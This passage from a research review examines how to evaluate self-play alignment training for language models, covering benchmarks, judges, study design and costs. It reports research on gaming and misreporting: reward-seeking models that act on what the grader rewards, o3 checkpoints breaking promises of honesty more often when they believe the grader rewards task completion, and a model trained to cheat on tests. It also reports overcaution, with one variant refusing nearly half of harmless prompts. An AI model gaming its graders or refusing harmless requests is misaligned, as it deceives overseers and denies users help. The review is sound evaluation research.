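On Qwen, plain self-play cut harmful responses by almost two thirds but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points. Self-play probably did not cause that drop, because training on fixed attacks lowered the win rate by 14 points. Adding the fine-tuning restored the win rate but reversed some of the safety gain. Self-play without private reasoning gave the fewest harmful responses on Qwen, with a win rate within half a point of the best. On the ordinary Llama model, however, this variant answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the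 full method. Choosing settings on Qwen alone could therefore have produced a Llama model that refuses nearly half of the harmless prompts in this test.

WildGuard supplied the rewards and also scored some of the tests, so the models may have learned only to score well on WildGuard. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the 7B Qwen model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard. Harmful responses on HarmBench fell to 14.2%, slightly lower than with WildGuard. Three adaptive attack methods, which revise their prompts in response to the model, also succeeded less often when other judges scored the responses. But the strongest, which works over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 62% to 80% of cases against the trained Qwen models, down from 76% to 88%.

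The game does not reward accuracy, so any improvement in honesty would be a side effect. A defender can earn full reward with a harmless but false answer.

### Broad gains from a small change in training

Jagadeesh and colleagues evaluated alignment far more broadly than self-play papers do, though their own method is not self-play. They wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction, and gave each conversation criteria for a good response. They trained one model on a mixture of 5% this data and 95% standard reinforcement learning data, and a baseline on standard data alone with the same amount of compute.

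The first model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that others had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version, the 5% came entirely from conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on coding tasks.

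One kind of training can therefore improve many measures at once, even though the correlations between existing models are weak. It is uncertain how far this extends to other base models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with their own training data, but got much weaker results on two newer models. They suspect that their data was not good enough to teach those models much, or that the models had less room to improve.

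A trick that works on only one benchmark can't explain improvement on so many tests, but a general tendency to infer what graders prefer could.

### Reward-seeking as an alternative explanation

A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a judge in an evaluation or a monitor after release. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically. Developers therefore can't distinguish them by their high scores or by training them further on more varied tasks, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full reward on those tasks too.

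Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that follow their developers from models that seek reward. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the second, these preferences are reversed. Both copies were then given a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor to be honest. A model that follows its developers should break the promise less often after training on the first set than after the second, while a reward-seeking model should break it more often.

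Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards task completion (%) | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint looked very honest in one condition and very dishonest in the other. On 14 coding evaluations, beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style also gained influence during training. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership. This control makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more suggestible. In a separate experiment, an open model trained to cheat on tests moved towards the grader's preference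 by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran the same test on an open model, Olmo 3, comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and did not replicate the effect. This kind of training therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though model size, the amount of training and the tasks may all explain the difference.

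The variety of the training may matter too. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model of training, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Let $p$ be the share of responses in which a model reasons about its grader. In a simplified version of the model,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_G - s_T)$$

where $s_G$ is the average reward with such reasoning and $s_T$ the average reward without it. The share grows whenever reasoning about the grader pays better. Both kinds of skill improve with practice, but they may differ in how well they transfer to other tasks. If training divides its compute evenly among $N$ tasks, and practice on one task is worth $c$ times as much on any other, a skill improves on each task at the relative speed

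$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,c}{N}$$

With one task, the speed is 1 for any skill. With 20 tasks, it is 0.34 for a skill with $c = 0.3$ and 0.07 for one with $c = 0.02$. If guessing what the grader will reward is the skill that transfers, it improves almost five times as fast as task-specific skill. The values of $c$ are invented, and the conclusion depends on that assumption about transfer. The post warns against taking the details too seriously, because the model treats each response as either reward-seeking or not and assumes that neither kind of skill helps the other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test the argument.

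Prompt evolution resembles the case the toy model describes. It makes the prompts more varied while the same reward model scores every response, so the reward model's preferences stay constant across prompts. It isn't known whether methods such as SPPO and eva produce reward-seeking in models with seven to nine billion parameters. Such models may never reason about a grader, but they can still learn to write at the length and in the confident tone that many graders favour, which would have much the same effect on scores.

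### Tests that separate the explanations

Agreement among similar graders is weak evidence against either form of grader-pleasing. Suppose a method is equally likely to have improved a model's responses in general or to have only taught the model to please graders. If five similar judges would all prefer the new model with a probability of 90% in the first case and 80% in the second, their agreement raises the probability of a general improvement from 50% to just 53%. If a check of factual accuracy would show a gain with a probability of 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, seeing that gain would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but any test result helps distinguish the two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other.

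| Test | If the model has improved in general | If it has learned to please graders |
|---|---|---|
| Check factual claims in its responses against sources | Accuracy rises along with the win rate | The win rate rises alone |
| Set tasks where the visible and the real result can differ, such as passing a program's tests and fixing the program | The real result improves | Only the visible result improves |
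| Give the model good reason to believe that nobody will grade the task | The gain remains | The gain shrinks |
| Instil opposite beliefs about the grader | Behaviour stays close to what the developers want | Behaviour follows the supposed grader |

The first test detects a model that has learned a persuasive style, but it can miss a reward-seeking model that expects someone to check its facts. The third depends on whether the model believes what it is told. Højmark and colleagues quote a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test, and sided with the users. They therefore instil beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt, so their method requires fine-tuning access. A self-play study should apply it to both the base model and the trained one, because the base model may already be reward-seeking.

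### What human evaluation adds and costs

Human ratings show directly whether people prefer the new responses, which a judge model can only estimate. They measure accuracy less well if raters simply choose the response they like, and raters can't easily notice a false statement on a subject they don't know. In the comparison by Feuer and colleagues, Chatbot Arena votes had correlations of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, which are higher than Arena-Hard's but far from perfect.

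Experts can add more by checking specific claims. They can also write the criteria for a good response and leave the scoring to a model, so that their work can be reused across many evaluations. HealthBench, one of the tests on which Jagadeesh and colleagues found substantial gains, uses criteria written by physicians. The criteria fix what counts as a good answer, but the model applying them can still make mistakes.

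Gutierrez and colleagues describe human annotation as the gold standard but note that a large leaderboard built on it is costly. The following rough estimates use invented rates. If three people each compare two responses to 500 prompts, at five minutes per comparison, they need 125 hours in total. At $30 an hour, that costs $3,750, compared with about $20 for an Arena-Hard evaluation. An expert who needs 20 minutes to check a response would take 67 hours to check both models' responses to 100 prompts, which would cost about $6,700 at $100 an hour. If about a fifth of the responses contain a false statement, an unpaired comparison on 100 prompts can detect a difference of about 11 points or more. It would therefore reveal a large drop in accuracy but would probably miss a drop of five points.

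## A study that would support a general claim

To claim that a method improves alignment in general, researchers need human ratings, a second base model and much more evidence besides. Neither human ratings nor a second base model is needed for the narrower claim that one model improved on one benchmark.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The table lists claims from narrowest to broadest, with the minimum evidence needed to support each. Each claim also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

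| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| This trained model improved on this benchmark | One training run, with paired results on enough prompts to rule out chance |
| The method improves this base model on this benchmark | Repeated runs of the method and of a matched baseline |
| The improvement comes from self-play | Controls that keep the extra training, prompts and scoring but leave out self-play |
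| The improvement carries over to new prompts | Held-out prompts from another source, compared with every evolved prompt and checked for contamination |
| The responses are better by more than one judge's taste | Judges unrelated to the reward model, a sample of human ratings and checks of factual claims |
| The method works on models of a stated kind | About eight base models from several developers, chosen in advance |
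| The method improves alignment across models, prompts and measures | All of the above in one study, with separate results for preference, safety and honesty on every model |

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that a good score on a prediction benchmark supports a claim only if further assumptions hold, and that these assumptions depend on the kind of claim. For example, researchers have used ImageNet, a test of image recognition, to measure engineering progress, and the Fragile Families Challenge to study how predictable people's lives are.

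### Rankings and absolute scores

A benchmark may be better at showing which of two models is stronger than at showing by how much. Moritz Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but model rankings often do. His best example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that is similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking stayed the same.

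If this held for self-play, the finding that a method beats its matched baseline would generalise more reliably than the finding that it adds 8.5 points. But Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable, partly because some models have had more training on tasks like those in the test. Zhang and colleagues, who recommend equal fine-tuning before every test, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. After equal fine-tuning, the average correlation was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

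Hardt also warns that when many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the best ones, and that judge models favour their own output. A few human labels can correct a judge's bias, but if the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Most of this evidence concerns rankings of models, and rankings of training methods may be even less stable. In Li's experiments, SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Some decisions also depend on absolute figures. If one model gives harmful responses to 6% of attacks and another to 13%, the first is safer, but a company still has to decide whether 6% is acceptable.

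In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether benchmark scores track progress in alignment and safety. They accept that scores tracked real progress when researchers were asking whether machines could behave intelligently, because those tasks have answers that don't depend on who evaluates them. But whether a model is aligned or safe depends on criteria that people have to work out together, and nobody has yet established that scores track progress on such questions. A high rank on a safety benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than a high rank on ImageNet was.

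### Dividing 24 pairs of runs

Suppose a research group can afford 24 pairs of training runs. In each pair, the same base model goes through the self-play method once and through the matched baseline once, and the difference between the two scores is one estimate of the gain. The group has to choose how many base models to use. With $M$ models and $R$ pairs per model, the variance of the average gain is

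$$\text{Var}(\bar{g}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{M R}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the true gain across models, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the measured gain across pairs of runs on one model. Because $M$ times $R$ is always 24, the second term is the same for every design, and using more models shrinks the first term.

The table assumes that $\sigma_b$ is 3.5 points and $\sigma_r$ is 2. Both values are invented, but the first is realistic because the seven gains from CoSPlay had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which includes chance variation. The last column gives the typical margin of a 95% interval when the group has to estimate the spread from its own results.

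| Models | Pairs per model | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2.5 | ±32 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.8 | ±5.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.3 | ±3.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.1 | ±2.4 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.8 | ±1.7 |

With two models, the standard error would stay at about 2.5 points however many runs the group added. The margin of error would be very large because two gains give almost no information about how much the gain varies between models.

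*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the same result for tests of coding agents. With a fixed number of runs, the most precise average comes from running the agent once on each new variant of a task. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) applies the idea to judge models using generalisability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources and is often used in language testing. In Kishore's simulated data, one judge with one prompt wording had a reliability of 0.74, where 1 would mean no error. Calling the same judge five times raised it only to 0.78, while four calls divided between two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances for illustration, so these numbers are not estimates for real judges. Truong and Koyejo, in *AI Measurement Science*, use the same theory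 to work out how many items and raters an evaluation needs.

Better evidence comes from animal research, where laboratories are analogous to base models. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, simulated experiments using data from 440 studies of stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Dividing the same number of animals among two to four laboratories, instead of using one, raised by up to 42 percentage points the share of experiments whose 95% interval contained the true effect. Most of the improvement came from adding a second laboratory, according to the commentary *Reproducible preclinical research*.

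*A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* explains why adding animals in a single laboratory made the estimates less accurate. A larger sample makes more of that laboratory's peculiarities statistically significant. Across 152 comparisons between mouse genotypes, single-laboratory studies had found 46 of the 53 differences that held up in three laboratories, but also 59 that did not. Repeating runs on a single base model carries the same risk of mistaking that model's peculiarities for general effects.

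The group should therefore train 24 models once each if it only wants to estimate the average gain. But single runs can't separate differences between models from chance. If one model gains 8 points and another loses 3, the method may suit the first model better, or one of the runs may have been lucky. The spread of all 24 gains can't separate the two sources of variation either. Its expected variance is their sum, $3.5^2 + 2^2 = 16.25$, and any other two variances with the same sum would produce the same spread.

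With three pairs per model, the differences between pairs on the same model give a separate estimate of $\sigma_r$. With eight models, a typical 95% interval for $\sigma_r$ would run from 1.5 to 3.0 points, and the group could estimate each model's own gain to within about 2.4 points. Eight models with three pairs each is therefore a sensible compromise. It is also more practical than using 24 base models, because many of those would probably be closely related and each would need its own tuning and software work.

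The formula leaves out error from the choice of test prompts. If every run uses the same prompts, differences in their difficulty cancel within each pair, as *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) notes for the maps on which it compared two kinds of agent. But prompts that happen to suit the self-play method raise the measured gain on every model, and only a larger or more varied set of prompts reduces that error.

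### The order of work

The group should decide as much as possible before it sees any results, because it can easily find a claim that fits results it has already seen.

1. State the claim and the smallest gain that would matter. With eight models and three pairs each, a true average gain of 4.3 points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. If a gain of 2 points would matter, the group needs more models.
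2. Split the prompts into training, development and test sets before rewriting any of them.
3. Register the analysis: the base models, baseline, measures, number of rounds, random seeds and treatment of failed runs.
4. Tune the method and the baseline with equal effort on models outside the eight. Add the chosen settings to the registration. If each of the eight needs its own settings, register the search procedure and run it on development prompts.
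5. Train all 24 pairs, and check that different seeds really produce different models.
6. Score the final test once.
7. Publish every result by model and measure, including those from runs that broke down.

The calculation in the first step needs a realistic estimate of the spread. Li states that five seeds per variant give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, but the measured spread implies that the difference would have to be about 7 points after correction for multiple comparisons.

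*Memory or a Clock?* is a useful model for the registration itself. Its plan file fixed the budget and a rule for choosing 30 seeds before any run started, so nobody could replace an unlucky seed later. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, also registered the direction and expected size of 13 results, with replacement wording for each in case it failed. It then scored the test data only once, and nine of the 13 results came out as stated.

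A group should register its plan in a public registry, so that outsiders can check when it did so. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) instead froze its plan in a private repository and published a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash lets readers check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but they have to take the date on trust.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a protocol in a public registry on 25 March 2026, with rules for which future models would qualify, and then tested six models that came out afterwards. This is a stronger safeguard than registration alone, because nobody could have chosen those models for their results. A self-play group could similarly commit to training the next open model of a given size from each of several developers.

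Publishing results separately for each model and measure matters because an average can hide disagreement between tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), about 59% of the random variance in safety scores came from the interaction between model and benchmark, so which model looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark. An overall safety score had a reliability of only 0.25, although with five models the interval around that estimate ran from 0 to 0.88.

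### Results that would defeat the claim

The group should also register the results that would count against the claim. Suppose its registered criterion is an average gain of at least 4 points in win rate over the matched baseline, with no loss of more than 2 points in safety or factual accuracy. The table below assumes that the margin is 3.1 points, as expected.

| Average gain in win rate | 95% interval | Conclusion |
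|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.6 to 3.6 | The claim is false |
| 2.0 | −1.1 to 5.1 | Undecided |
| 5.0 | 1.9 to 8.1 | The method helps, but perhaps by less than 4 points |
| 7.5 | 4.4 to 10.6 | The gain is at least 4 points |

Safety and accuracy need the same treatment. The whole interval has to lie above −2 points, so a small test that finds no significant loss is not enough. Checking the facts in 100 responses per model would rarely be precise enough.

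The claim would fail, even with a large gain in win rate, if the gain disappeared against any one of the matched controls. It would also fail if the gain appeared only under judges related to the reward model, or only on test prompts that closely resemble prompts in the training set.

A loss on one model is harder to interpret. If all three pairs on that model show a clear loss, the method does not work on every model, though the average gain may still be real. If the group then excluded that model's family from the claim, the new claim would need testing on further models, because the group would have chosen it after seeing the results.

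### Cost and cheaper options

Whether a group can afford 48 training runs, plus the tuning and extra controls, depends mainly on the size of the models. Li's 240 or so runs took about 235 hours on one graphics processor at roughly $3 an hour, so 48 similar runs would cost about $140. Those were short runs on models with at most seven billion parameters. Training a 32-billion-parameter model as in the programming study, on 256 processors for about 44 hours, would cost about $34,000 per run at the same hourly price, or $1.6 million for 48 runs.

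For small models, human ratings may cost more than training. At the non-expert rates assumed earlier, paying three people to compare responses to 100 prompts for each of eight models would cost $6,000.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmark culture already favours groups with a lot of compute, and a rule requiring 48 runs for every paper would make this worse. That is a good reason not to demand the full study from everyone, but results on one or two base models are still not evidence for a general claim.

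The alternative that takes the least work is to make a narrower claim. A group that has repeated its runs on one Gemma model can say that the method improves that model on Arena-Hard, which is useful to anyone who works with that model. Similarly, in Kishore's simulation, the reliability of the panel's combined score rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if a researcher cares only about its three judges, but the result then can't be generalised to other judges.

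Statistical adjustment can make existing runs more informative, though it is little help to a small study. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) used training records to adjust comparisons between image-recognition models. The adjustment reduced variance by 34.1%, which made 50 runs about as precise as 76 unadjusted ones. With fewer than 15 runs, estimating the adjustment added more error than the adjustment removed.

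Eight groups could also share the work, each training three pairs on a different base model with the same code and registration. Li's released software would help, since it already includes SPIN and runs every method through the same data and evaluation steps. Differences between the groups' equipment and habits would be hard to separate from differences between the models. To measure the group differences, each group could train one additional pair on a model common to all eight.

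A group that can do only a few training runs can still release its checkpoints, so that others can try new prompts, judges and safety tests without repeating the training. Zhang and colleagues made 1,464 fine-tuned models from 61 released models, which gives an idea of how much others can do with public weights. The group should also release the matched baseline's checkpoints, because others need them to measure the gain. Testing another base model or random seed would still require new training runs.
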